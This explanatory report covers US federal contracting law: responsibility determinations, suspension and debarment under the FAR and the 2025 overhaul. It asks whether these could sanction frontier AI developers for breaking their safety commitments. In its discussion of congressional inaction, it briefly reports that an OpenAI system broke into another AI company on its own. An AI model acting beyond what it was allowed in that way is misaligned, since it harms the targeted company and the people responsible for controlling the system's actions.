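# Responsibility determinations and debarment as sanctions for AI developers' safety lapses

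## What does excluding a company from federal contracts mean, and why consider it for AI developers?

Exclusion from federal contracting means that the United States government refuses to buy from a company or person it does not trust. Debarment, the strongest form of exclusion, applies to every agency of the executive branch for a fixed period, typically three years. Agencies ordinarily use it after fraud, bribery or a serious failure on a government contract, but they could in principle also use it against the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Under the simplest version of the proposal, a developer that breaks its safety commitments would lose its federal business.

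### Who buys, and who can refuse

Federal agencies make most of their purchases under a common rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Each agency has its own contracting officers, the officials authorized to award and administer contracts, and a large software company may deal with many of them at once. Two agencies matter most for AI. The Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the War Department, buys AI for military use. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices that other agencies can use, and it has begun to write purchasing terms specifically for AI. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that GSA had issued an AI purchasing policy for immediate use, ahead of formal rulemaking.

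An agency that loses confidence in a supplier can respond in several ways, which differ greatly in scope. The narrowest affects a single contract. Before every award, the contracting officer must find that the bidder is "responsible", meaning capable and trustworthy enough to receive the contract. According to Holland & Knight's *Understanding The Nonprocurement Suspension Process*, the officer considers, among other things, whether the bidder has the money to do the work, how it performed in the past, and whether its record of integrity and business ethics is satisfactory. A bidder that fails this test loses that contract but can immediately bid on others, at the same agency or another.

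If the work is already under way, the agency can terminate the contract or decline to renew it. The company loses that agency's business but can still sell to other agencies.

A different official, the agency's suspending and debarring official, decides whether to exclude a company government-wide. This official can suspend a company, which excludes it temporarily while an investigation or legal proceeding runs, or debar it for a fixed term. Debarment typically lasts three years, according to *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting* (McAdams, Elling and colleagues, 2026). Under *Subpart 9.4* (2026), the part of the FAR that governs exclusion, one agency's decision applies throughout the executive branch. If the Navy's official debarred a software firm, NASA could not give it a new contract unless the head of NASA or a delegate set out compelling reasons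 in writing. When several agencies have an interest in the same firm, an interagency committee decides which one takes the lead.

The legal test for exclusion is "present responsibility", which is essentially whether the government can trust the company now to deal honestly. Neither the FAR nor its counterpart for grants defines the phrase, and Holland & Knight warn that its interpretation can vary between agencies and between individual officials. Past misconduct is evidence but does not settle the question, since a firm may have dismissed the people responsible and repaired its controls. For the same reason, many cases never end in exclusion. National Law Review's *Suspension and Debarment* describes negotiated outcomes as common. These are usually administrative agreements, in which the firm typically accepts reforms and monitoring and keeps its eligibility.

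*Subpart 9.4* limits the use of exclusion as a sanction because it permits debarment and suspension only to protect the government, not to punish. An official therefore has to justify debarment as a precaution, even though the company may well experience it as a penalty.

Grants, loans and other assistance fall under a parallel set of rules, usually called the nonprocurement rule, at Part 180 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. McAdams and colleagues point out that the Small Business Administration acted under this rule, not the FAR, when it suspended nearly 7,000 Minnesota borrowers for suspected fraud at the end of 2025. The two systems recognize each other's exclusions, so a company that an agency debars under either one loses access to federal contracts, grants and loans.

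### The exclusion list

Agencies learn of each other's exclusions through the System for Award Management, a public database that GSA runs at SAM.gov. Each record lists the company's name, the agency that excluded it, the cause, the effect and the date the exclusion ends. The agency must enter an exclusion within three working days of its start.

Contracting officers must check these records twice in every competition, first when bids or proposals arrive and again immediately before the award. If a bidder is listed, the officer cannot consider its offer unless the agency head finds, in writing, a compelling reason to do so. A company can be listed before a final decision on debarment. Under Subpart 9.4, it becomes ineligible as soon as an official proposes to debar it, before the official has heard its answer.

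An agency may continue an excluded company's existing contracts unless the agency head directs otherwise. Without a written finding of compelling reasons, however, it may not add new work, exercise an option to extend, or order more than the guaranteed minimum under an indefinite-quantity contract. An agency might therefore keep using an AI model for some time after the model's developer is debarred. How soon the exclusion hurt the developer would depend on how much of its federal business came from new orders.

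### Why AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, analyze documents and carry out tasks across many subjects. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office hired four such companies, it similarly described them as firms that "lead development of the most advanced AI models and technologies" (CDAO, 2025). Officials have since used the word "frontier" more loosely. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* applies it to eight companies, including Oracle, which is better known for databases and cloud computing than for training models.

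The leading developers have each published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. For example, a developer might promise to test each new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that has it until certain protections are in place. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The companies write and revise these policies themselves, so each company decides how demanding its commitments are.

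The case for using federal purchasing starts from the difficulty of regulating AI developers any other way. Congress has long been reluctant to regulate the technology industry, and even narrow bills have failed, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Associated Press report on what followed after an OpenAI system broke into another AI company on its own. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. Both sought information from the company. Agencies, by contrast, already have the power to exclude contractors and can use it without waiting for Congress, provided that a safety lapse counts as a valid cause. That condition may be hard to meet, because the causes written into the FAR deal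 mainly with crime and with misconduct on public contracts.

The breach did not stop federal agencies from buying OpenAI's models. In September 2026, the month of the senators' letters, GSA announced a new agreement to supply them across government until the end of 2028. Searches of news coverage up to December 2026 found no AI developer that an agency had suspended or debarred over a safety lapse. SAM.gov would hold the definitive record, and news coverage could miss a case, though the exclusion of a company as prominent as OpenAI would be hard to keep quiet.

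The closest case came earlier in 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of its models for surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon used a separate legal route, and its reason was close to the opposite of a safety lapse. That episode accounts for much of the unease about giving officials more reasons to exclude companies. In Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout*, an anonymous source in technology contracting described a worry that the administration might turn suspension and debarment "against firms that aren't in lockstep with the latest executive priorities", though the source had no actual debarment to point to. The objection still has force against the safety proposal, because an official with the discretion to debar a developer for weak safeguards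 would answer to whichever administration was in office, and administrations may disagree about whether a given restriction is a safeguard or an obstruction.

### How much federal business is there to lose?

The threat of exclusion influences a company only to the extent that the company values the contracts it would lose. The clearest figures are from July 2025, when CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each. The ceiling is the most the government may spend under an award, and actual payments can be much lower. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the work, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

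In the next, broader round, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) dates the announcement to May 1, 2026. Google, OpenAI and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, returned from the 2025 round, but Anthropic did not. The newcomers were Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and the startup Reflection. According to Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026), some of the eight already had active contracts, while others had only agreements that formal contracts would follow. OpenAI said its listing referred to a deal it had struck earlier in the year. The announcement is good evidence of how widely the Pentagon now buys AI, but the Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay any of the companies.

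Most civilian AI contracting runs through OneGov, a GSA program that negotiates one set of terms for all agencies. In its first AI deals, OpenAI charged $1 per agency, Google charged $0.47, and Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through the program, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to a GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. At those prices, losing a promotional OneGov deal in early 2026 would have cost a developer almost no revenue.

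That is changing. Under the agreement described in FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, agencies pay for what they use, at half the normal rate. Anthropic followed in October 2026 with a 40 percent discount, also on pay-for-use terms, even though its legal fight with the Pentagon was still going on, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Google has kept its old price for now, and FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reports that its deal now runs to February 28, 2027. Payments under the OpenAI and Anthropic deals could grow large if officials come to rely on the tools, but nearly all of that income would come from the kind of new order that exclusion stops. Neither deal commits the government to a minimum purchase, so an excluded developer would have no guaranteed minimum to cushion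 the loss.

ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) reports GSA's claim that OneGov has saved more than $1.8 billion, about $1.6 billion of it on AI. These savings are money that agencies did not pay, so the figure doesn't measure what developers earn from the government. It may indicate how much developers want the government as a customer, since they gave up the difference. But it overstates what they gave up, because many agencies would presumably have bought far less at full price.

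The disclosed federal AI deals are small compared with the developers' revenue. Even if the government spent a full $200 million award in one year, it would be less than 5 percent of revenue for any developer earning more than $4 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic both had annualized revenue above that level by the end of 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, and $200 million is less than 0.1 percent of that. Based on the disclosed AI deals alone, a leading developer could lose its federal customers without much financial strain.

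Exclusion matters more than those percentages suggest, for two reasons. First, developers get more than payment from the government. Biddle found that all four of the 2025 agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information between the company and the Pentagon. The OneGov terms also extend to state, local and tribal governments, and OpenAI says its new agreement could reach about 23 million people. Second, several of these companies sell the government much more than AI. Debarment covers all of a contractor's divisions unless the official limits it, so Google could lose new federal orders for cloud computing and office software as well as its Gemini models. Microsoft and Amazon are in a similar position. A company like Anthropic, which sells little besides its models, has far less federal revenue at risk.

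## Can a contracting officer turn down a developer over its safety record?

A contracting officer can refuse a developer one contract because of its safety record if the officer can connect that record to the FAR's standards for contractors and to the work the agency is buying. The officer needs neither the suspending and debarring official's approval nor a prior court finding that the developer broke the law. But the officer may not turn the refusal into a standing policy against the company.

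A responsibility determination concerns the company more than the product. The Congressional Research Service report *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Manuel, 2014) describes responsibility as an attribute of the contractor, and price and qualifications as attributes of the bid. An agency can therefore score whether an AI model leaks confidential data when it compares offers, while whether the developer ran the dangerous-capability tests it had promised is a question about the developer's responsibility.

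### The standards a bidder must meet

The rules are in Subpart 9.1 of the FAR. Most agencies now follow a rewritten version, which the FAR Council, the interagency body that maintains the rulebook, published as part of its *FAR Overhaul*. Under this version, the officer must find a bidder nonresponsible unless there is a clear indication that it is responsible. Signing the contract counts as a finding that the bidder is responsible, and the officer keeps the supporting documents on file.

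Section 9.104-1 sets seven general standards. A bidder must have enough money; a satisfactory performance record; a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics; the necessary organization, controls and skills; and the necessary equipment. It must also be able to meet the schedule and be legally eligible for the award.

The "integrity and business ethics" standard is the most obvious one to apply to a broken safety commitment, but the FAR doesn't define the phrase. A rule issued in 2000 tied it to compliance with particular bodies of law, but lasted only a year. If a developer falsely told customers it had completed its safety tests, an officer would have a direct reason to doubt its honesty. The officer would find it much harder to fault the integrity of a developer that missed its own deadline for a safeguard and said so publicly.

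The standard on organization and controls may fit better, and an officer relying on it would not have to accuse anyone of dishonesty. It covers, where appropriate, "safety programs applicable to materials to be produced or services to be performed". Because the wording includes services, a developer's procedures for testing and safeguarding the model it is selling could plausibly count as a safety program. This reading is untested. The drafters presumably had factories and building sites in mind, and a developer could answer that the phrase refers to physical safety.

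The performance standard is less useful here because it concerns how the company carried out earlier contracts. An accident during a developer's internal testing, with no customer involved, would not ordinarily fall under it.

### What the officer knows about the bidder

Much of the officer's information comes from the bidder's own certifications. When a contract is likely to exceed the simplified acquisition threshold, currently $350,000 for most purchases, the solicitation includes form 52.209-5. On it, bidders state whether they or their principals are currently excluded, have recent convictions or pending charges for offenses such as fraud and bribery, owe overdue federal taxes, or have recently lost a contract for default. Commercial purchases use an equivalent form. Above $750,000, companies with substantial federal business also use form 52.209-7 to report legal proceedings from the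 past five years, but only proceedings connected with a federal contract or grant.

If a bidder reports a problem on the first form, the officer must ask for more information. The officer must also notify the agency's suspension and debarment staff of any indictment, charge, conviction or civil judgment, and of any federal tax debt above $15,000. Neither form has questions about safety tests, AI incidents or voluntary commitments, so a developer could answer every question truthfully and reveal nothing about its safety record.

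The officer must also check government records. For years these were in the Federal Awardee Performance and Integrity Information System (FAPIIS). Agencies proposed the rules to implement it in a 2009 Federal Register notice. The system combined exclusions, past performance reviews, terminations for default and earlier findings of nonresponsibility. Officers had to weigh this information, but not all of it was necessarily relevant. For instance, an expired debarment or trouble on a contract for a completely different product might have little bearing on whether the company is responsible now.

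An officer would more likely learn of a safety lapse from outside these systems. *FAR Overhaul* allows officers to consult publications, customers, suppliers, trade associations and other agencies. An officer could read an independent evaluator's report on a model, or the developer's own account of an incident, and ask the company about it. But the rule only directs officers to consider using such sources, so one who checked only the certifications and the government's records could easily miss the lapse.

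If the officer makes a negative finding about a small business, the officer must refer it to the Small Business Administration (SBA). The SBA can overrule the finding by issuing a Certificate of Competency, and the agency must then award the contract to the firm. Google and OpenAI are too large for this protection, but a young AI company might qualify, depending on the size limit for the type of work.

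An agency can also buy a developer's product through a reseller. In that case the reseller is the bidder and generally has to decide whether the developer is responsible. The officer may examine the developer directly, using the same standards, when that is in the government's interest.

### What the FAR overhaul changed

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR in April 2025. The FAR Council posted its new text for Part 9 on August 21, according to *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). Agencies then adopted it through class deviations, which are standing permissions to depart from the codified FAR. Koses (2025) instructed GSA staff in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 9* to follow the new text instead of the codified one starting November 3, 2025.

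The new Subpart 9.1 keeps the burden of proof on the contractor, although it could be read as shifting it there. Section 9.103 now has a paragraph containing only the requirement that a bidder "must affirmatively demonstrate its responsibility". The codified section, *9.103 Policy* (2026), has the same requirement at the end of a longer paragraph, after a warning that choosing a supplier on price alone can be a false economy. The Council cut that warning. The rule that an officer must find a bidder nonresponsible when clear information is lacking was also already in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). Schwabe (2025), a law firm that compared the two versions, similarly describes the Part 9 changes as focused on word count, streamlining and plain language.

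Other edits did change the substance. The codified FAR presumes a bidder nonresponsible if it has recently been "seriously" deficient in performing a contract, and the overhaul dropped that word. It also deleted section 9.104-2 on special standards, a change that matters more for AI. Under the older text, preserved in *Part 9--Contractor Qualifications*, an officer who needed more than the general standards for a particular purchase would develop special ones with the help of specialists. The officer had to state them in the solicitation and apply them to every bidder. Koses notes that this material "may be moved to non-regulatory content", meaning guidance without the force of a rule.

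The Council proposed a permanent version on September 18, 2026. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, calls the further changes to Part 9 relatively modest. The table compares the three versions on the relevant points.

| Subject | Codified FAR | 2025 overhaul text | September 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear information is lacking | Officer must find the bidder nonresponsible | Same | No reported change |
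| Burden of showing responsibility | On the bidder | Same | No reported change |
| Special standards | Officer develops them where a purchase needs them | Deleted | No reported restoration; 9.104-2 now covers how to apply the general standards |
| Past performance that counts against the bidder by presumption | Serious deficiency | Any deficiency | Serious deficiency |
| Government records on the bidder | FAPIIS | FAPIIS | "Integrity records", a broader term |

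The legal position is unusual because most agencies follow deviations from FAR text that is still codified. OMB (2026), the White House budget office that oversees procurement policy, describes the deviations as temporary and the proposed rules as the formal process for adding the changes to the FAR. Wiley's second installment reports that virtually all agencies have adopted the deviations and that the proposals set no date for final rules. Comments on the Part 9 proposal were due by October 19, 2026, and news coverage up to October 7 showed no final rule. The short comment period suggests that the Council wants to move quickly, so a final rule could have followed by December, but that would have been very fast for a federal rulemaking.

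### How closely do reviewers look?

A losing bidder can protest the officer's decision at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, or at the Court of Federal Claims. Both give the officer wide discretion. GAO will generally uphold a refusal unless the bidder shows that the refusal lacked a reasonable basis or that the officer acted in bad faith. The court similarly asks whether the decision was arbitrary or contrary to law. A developer that lost a contract over a documented safety lapse would therefore probably struggle to overturn the decision if the officer had explained how the lapse was relevant to the work.

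Competitors can also protest when an officer approves a firm they consider untrustworthy. GAO hears such protests only in limited circumstances, for example when evidence raises serious concerns that the officer ignored relevant information. In *FCi Federal* (2014), it upheld a protest because the officer had approved a firm without properly considering the Justice Department's fraud allegations against a related company. The leading court case, *Impresa Construzioni Geom. Domenico Garufi v. United States* (2001), concerned a Navy contract in Sicily. The winning group included companies linked to a man who had faced proceedings over bid rigging and Mafia involvement. The appeals court accepted that officers ordinarily need not explain a positive finding, but it ordered this officer to answer questions about the basis for his decision. The Court of Federal Claims then concluded that he had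 not made an independent and informed determination.

Under these decisions, a rival AI developer might have grounds for a protest if the officer knew of credible evidence that the winner had lied about its safety tests but never considered it. The rival would have a much weaker case if the evidence showed only that its own safeguards were stronger than the winner's, because both decisions involved alleged crime or fraud. Neither decision required the officer to reject the firm once the officer had properly considered the evidence.

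### Why repeated refusals can be unlawful

An agency that keeps denying a company contracts for the same reason may be debarring it in practice. Lawyers call this de facto debarment, and it is unlawful because the company loses government business without the notice and chance to respond that formal debarment provides.

The problem is most acute when an officer rejects a company for dishonesty. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), officers refused contracts to a dairy supplier for lack of integrity, and the company did not learn of the charges in time to answer them. The federal appeals court in Washington held that if the government effectively shuts a company out of government contracts by questioning its honesty, constitutional due process requires the government to tell the company the charges promptly and give it some opportunity to respond before acting.

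More than one refusal does not by itself prove de facto debarment. In *TLT Construction* (2001), the Court of Federal Claims looked for either a statement that the agency would give the company no future contracts or conduct that showed as much. Suppose an agency refuses a developer three times because the developer never has test results for the model it is offering. The agency has decided each competition on current evidence, and the developer can qualify next time by running the tests. If the agency instead copies the same memo about a two-year-old incident into each file, ignoring what the developer has since fixed, the refusals look much more like a ban. An official who wants a ban has to send the case to the suspending and debarring official.

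### A worked example

Suppose a public health agency wants an AI model to help its scientists analyze research on infectious diseases, but worries that the model might also help someone make a biological weapon. In the solicitation, the contracting officer requires each bidder to provide evidence that it has followed its own published safety framework for the model it is offering, including any biological tests the framework calls for, and to disclose any exceptions.

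Under the codified FAR, the officer could call this requirement a special standard. The overhaul text removes the express basis for special standards but probably does not forbid them, since the FAR has long let officers use sound practices that no law or rule prohibits. The officer would be safer presenting the requirement as evidence of the operational controls and safety programs that 9.104-1 already covers. In either case, federal law allows restrictive requirements only to the extent the agency needs them. Biological testing is clearly connected to this purchase, but a demand for proof of every promise in the framework, including those about unreleased models, would be harder to defend.

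The requirement also needs careful wording because a company with strict commitments could fail it while a company with vague ones passes easily. A bidder with no framework could not comply, however good its safeguards. The officer could reduce these problems by setting a minimum list of tests for everyone and accepting equivalent evidence from bidders without a framework. But this would turn the requirement into the agency's own safety standard, and the agency would need specialists to write it.

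After bids arrive, the officer can ask for test reports, the dates of internal approvals and any outside evaluations. In a negotiated purchase, the officer should limit these requests to bidders in range for the award. Except as freedom of information law requires, the FAR bars the officer from releasing responsibility information outside the government, which may reassure developers who worry about handing over sensitive results.

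If the evidence shows that the developer ran the tests and applied the safeguards, the officer can sign the contract. If the developer refuses to provide the evidence, the officer can find it nonresponsible, since the FAR treats failure to supply requested information as a possible ground for doing so. If the developer skipped a test, the officer should ask why and whether it has since run the test, and might reasonably still award the contract if the results are satisfactory. If the developer had certified in its bid that it had run the test, the officer would also have reason to question its integrity.

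To refuse the award, the officer must sign a determination stating the grounds. Under the overhaul text, the officer must also post the refusal in FAPIIS within three working days if it is based on integrity or past performance and the contract exceeds the simplified acquisition threshold. Most of that entry becomes public after 14 days, and other officers must take it into account in later awards. A refusal based only on weak operational controls does not have to be posted. This does less harm to the developer's reputation, but another agency could buy the same model without learning of the problem.

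The officer's finding also covers only the moment of award. If the developer abandons its framework six months later, the agency needs a contract term that lets it respond. Such a term could become harder to include because AI models are usually commercial products. Under the proposed rules for commercial buying, an agency would generally need a deviation to add a clause that the FAR does not prescribe for such purchases, according to National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026).

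Many federal AI purchases would not require a new responsibility determination. OneGov runs largely through existing GSA contracts, and an agency ordering under one generally does not have to repeat the determination. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's 2025 award as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside the FAR. The Pentagon could still ask for the same evidence before making such an agreement, but Subpart 9.1 would not require it to find the developer responsible.

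## How do suspension and debarment work, and may they be used to punish?

The government may not lawfully use suspension or debarment as punishment, so a company that has corrected its misconduct should normally stay eligible. A company may still see exclusion as a penalty, because under the FAR it can lose new federal work on the day its case begins, months before an official decides whether to debar it.

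The codified procedure is in *Subpart 9.4*. Most agencies now work from the FAR overhaul's rewording of Part 9, which may differ in detail.

### From referral to outcome

Suppose an Air Force auditor discovers that a software contractor has billed for hours nobody worked. The auditor reports it, and the Air Force refers the matter to its suspending and debarring official. Such officials may also open cases on their own initiative (Drabkin and Yukins 2024).

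The official may start with a pre-notice letter, which sets out the concern and invites the company to respond. The letter does not exclude the company from contracting, so the company can keep bidding while it responds. The official does not have to send this letter and can go straight to a formal notice.

That notice can be a notice of suspension or a notice of proposed debarment. Before issuing a notice of suspension, the official must conclude that the government needs immediate protection. A notice of proposed debarment must identify the cause and describe the conduct clearly enough for the company to answer. Either notice excludes the company at once.

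The company then has 30 days to respond in writing, in person or through a representative. To create a factual dispute, it must offer specific facts that contradict the notice, not just a general denial. It must also list its affiliates, any related legal proceedings and any similar actions by other agencies. Sacilotto's 2025 guide for practitioners, *A Long Overdue Update*, advises companies to request the agency's administrative record, the file of evidence behind the notice. Agencies don't have to enclose this file with the notice.

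If the response raises a genuine dispute about important facts, the company can usually demand a hearing, where it can bring a lawyer, present witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. It has no right to a hearing if the case rests on a conviction, a civil judgment or, for a suspension, an indictment. Prosecutors can also block a hearing on a suspension if the hearing would damage their case. According to Sacilotto, hearings are uncommon, partly because many agencies have no administrative law judges to run them. Most companies argue their case in written submissions and meetings with the official.

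If the facts are not in dispute, the official should decide on a proposed debarment within 45 days after the response period ends. A company that takes its full 30 days to respond could therefore be excluded for about 75 days before the decision, or longer if the official extends the deadline for good cause. Cases with disputed facts have no fixed deadline.

If the official debars the company, the term should reflect the seriousness of the cause and generally not exceed three years. A few causes have their own terms, such as up to five years for violations of the drug-free workplace law. The official can shorten the term later, for instance after a genuine change of ownership or management. The official can extend it to protect the government, but not solely because of the facts that led to the original debarment. A suspension ends after 12 months if no legal proceedings have begun, although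 prosecutors can request six more months.

The main alternative is an administrative agreement. The software contractor might repay the Air Force, dismiss the managers responsible, hire an outside monitor and report on its billing for several years. In return, the official would close the case without debarring the company. Within three working days, the official must enter the agreement in FAPIIS, where contracting officers will see it. The agreement can also hurt the company in a later case, because officials may weigh earlier agreements over similar conduct. The company could instead accept a voluntary exclusion, agreeing to stay out of federal contracting for a set period.

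### What counts as a cause, and how much proof is needed?

The official needs a cause listed in FAR 9.406-2 for debarment or 9.407-2 for suspension. The required proof depends on the cause and on whether the official wants to suspend or debar.

| Cause | Proof needed to debar | Proof needed to suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud or crime connected with a public contract; antitrust violations in bidding; bribery, theft, false statements, tax evasion and similar offenses; other offenses showing a serious lack of business integrity | Conviction or civil judgment | Adequate evidence |
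| Serious breach of a government contract, such as willful failure to perform or a history of poor performance | Preponderance of the evidence | Not a listed cause |
| Knowing failure by a principal to disclose credible evidence of certain crimes, False Claims Act violations or significant overpayments on a federal contract | Preponderance of the evidence | Adequate evidence |
| Overdue federal taxes above $10,000, unfair trade practices, drug-free workplace violations or a false arms-control certification | Preponderance of the evidence | Adequate evidence |
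| Intentional false "Made in America" labeling | Conviction, civil judgment or preponderance of the evidence | Adequate evidence |
| Violation of immigration rules on employment | Finding by the Attorney General or the Secretary of Homeland Security | Not a listed cause |
| Any other cause serious or compelling enough to affect present responsibility | Preponderance of the evidence | Adequate evidence |

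A preponderance of the evidence means the allegation is more likely true than not. Adequate evidence is a lower standard, roughly enough information to support a reasonable belief that the conduct occurred. The official should consider how credible the information is and whether anything corroborates the important allegations. An indictment for a listed offense automatically counts as adequate evidence.

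In the billing example, the official could suspend the contractor as soon as the auditor's documents supported a reasonable belief that it had committed fraud. To debar the contractor for fraud under the first row of the table, the official would need a conviction or civil judgment. Without one, the official could rely on the contractor's serious breach of the contract or on the final, catch-all cause, and would have to prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence.

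A company can give the government cause for debarment without losing at trial. The FAR's definition of a civil judgment includes settlements that create civil liability for the wrongdoing, and its definition of a conviction includes some deferred prosecution agreements. Sacilotto therefore recommends that lawyers negotiating a settlement consult specialists in government contracts before agreeing to terms.

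The catch-all cause gives officials the most freedom, and it would be the obvious starting point for a case about an AI developer's safety commitments. Even then, the official must explain why an event, however serious, casts doubt on the company's responsibility as a contractor.

An administration can also add causes without new legislation. In March 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to add a contract clause prohibiting "racially discriminatory DEI activities", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion programs that treat people differently by race or ethnicity. Blank Rome's *Debarment or Suspension Based on a DEI Program?* reports that the FAR Council then made breach of the clause a cause for suspension and debarment. The law firm sees several practical and legal barriers to excluding anyone on that basis. The codified text that took effect on March 13, before the order, does not contain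 this cause.

### What the January 2025 rule changed

The Department of Defense, GSA and NASA revised the FAR procedure, effective January 17, 2025, to bring it closer to the nonprocurement rule for grants and loans. The revision formally recognized pre-notice letters, added voluntary exclusion and introduced the definitions of conviction and civil judgment, but it did not change the causes for suspension or debarment.

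It also added seven factors to the 10 that an official should consider before debarring a company. No single factor is necessarily decisive. The original 10 mostly concern the company's response to the misconduct, such as whether it reported the problem promptly, cooperated with investigators, disciplined those responsible and improved its controls. Most of the additions concern how bad the misconduct was, including whether it was part of a pattern, how much harm it caused or could have caused, and whether senior people planned or tolerated it.

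The agencies declined to align the two systems on the effect of a proposed debarment. Under the nonprocurement rule, a proposal by itself leaves the recipient eligible until the official decides. Most commenters on the FAR revision wanted the same for contractors. According to the agencies' summary in the Federal Register (2025), they argued that an official who needs immediate protection can already suspend the company, and that a proposal alone should not exclude a company the official would not choose to suspend.

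The agencies answered that contracts and grants carry different risks. A contractor usually has to meet exact requirements for something the government needs, while a grant recipient typically works toward broader program goals for a public purpose. The agencies considered problems with contracts more likely to require immediate exclusion. They also denied that officials overuse proposed debarment and pointed to pre-notice letters as a milder alternative.

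This answer is only partly convincing. It gives a reason to expect more emergencies in contracting, but the FAR already lets officials suspend a contractor in an emergency. By contrast, a proposed debarment lets them exclude a contractor without first finding that immediate action is necessary. Pre-notice letters help only the companies that receive them. Sacilotto, who represents contractors, calls the agencies' reasons "debatable".

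### Why a reformed company should escape

Because suspension and debarment may not be used to punish, the official's decision depends on whether the contractor is presently responsible. A past fraud matters because it may predict another, and genuine reform makes another less likely and so weakens the case for exclusion.

Courts in Washington developed this principle over several decades. In *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964), a government farm agency had barred a trading company from doing business with it. The federal appeals court accepted that the government may refuse to deal with irresponsible firms, but held that fairness requires it to publish standards, give notice of specific charges and let the firm contest the evidence. *Old Dominion Dairy* later gave similar protections a constitutional basis.

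In *Roemer v. Hoffman* (1976), a federal district court held that a past offense does not settle whether a contractor is responsible today, so the official must consider evidence that the contractor has become trustworthy. In *Robinson v. Cheney* (1989), a federal appeals court explained that giving a contractor the chance to overcome a "blemished past" helps ensure that an agency debars it to protect the government and not to punish it.

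A reformed company has no right to avoid debarment. Once the official has established a cause, the company must prove that it is presently responsible and that debarment is unnecessary. The official has wide discretion to judge whether the proof is sufficient. During the 2025 revision, one commenter asked the agencies to define "present responsibility." They declined because the White House budget office had concluded in 1987 that a definition was unnecessary, but they referred the suggestion to the interagency committee on debarment.

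Suppose two contractors commit the same billing fraud. The first reports it, repays the money and dismisses the managers involved. The second denies everything until a court convicts it, then keeps the same managers in charge. An official could reasonably debar only the second, even though both did equal harm. This difference in treatment makes sense if debarment is meant to prevent future fraud rather than punish past fraud.

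### Does it punish anyway?

Critics of the system can point out that a company that depends on federal work may not survive exclusion, which is why, as Sacilotto notes, some have called it a "death knell". The company can lose that work before it has a chance to respond, and the official who proposed to debar it also decides the case. The rules on length resemble criminal sentencing as well, in that a more serious cause brings a longer term and the official considers time already spent under suspension. If the only concern were the risk of future misconduct, the term would depend more on how long the company needed to reform.

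The 2025 revision strengthened this objection by adding many factors about the gravity of the misconduct. It also replaced "sanctions" with "remedies" in the FAR's statement that exclusion must not be punishment. The agencies said they made this change for consistency with the rest of Part 9, and it did not affect what an excluded company loses.

Defenders can reply that a protective measure may be painful without being a punishment. Courts often take that view. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a regulator's fines and industry bans on bankers did not prevent a later criminal prosecution for the same conduct, because those measures were civil. The gravity of an offense also has some predictive value, since a fraud planned by senior managers is stronger evidence of how the company will behave than a junior employee's isolated lie. A debarred company can ask for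 a shorter term after new owners take over, and the official cannot extend the term merely because the original offense still seems outrageous.

The defense works well for a debarment that follows a full review of the evidence and the company's reforms, but less well for a proposed debarment, which may make a company lose important contracts even if the official later clears it.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, and other critics make the opposite complaint, that large contractors too often escape exclusion. In their view, an administrative agreement lets a company treat misconduct as a manageable expense, because the company pays for lawyers, a monitor and a training program and then keeps selling to the government. Small firms and individuals may not be able to afford to demonstrate reform in the same way. One commenter on the 2025 rule said that most exclusion actions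 seem to target individuals, some of whom cannot afford a lawyer.

On the usual view, prosecutors and courts punish contractors through criminal fines and civil damages, while the debarring official decides only whether the government can safely buy from them again. This division makes sense where another law provides a penalty, but it can leave serious but legal misconduct unpunished. An AI developer that breached a voluntary commitment might face no fine, and if it quickly repaired its safeguards, it would also have a strong argument against debarment.

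Congress has partly responded to the worry about leniency. Since 2012, appropriations acts have repeatedly barred agencies from contracting with a corporation convicted of a federal felony in the previous 24 months unless an agency has considered suspending or debarring it and found further action unnecessary. The official must consider the case but may still accept the company's reforms as sufficient.

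### The National Academies dispute

In July 2026, President Trump tested the ban on using exclusion to punish when he publicly called for suspension and debarment officials to review the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, whose work he had already condemned. The National Academies is a private institution that advises the government and receives federal money for much of its work.

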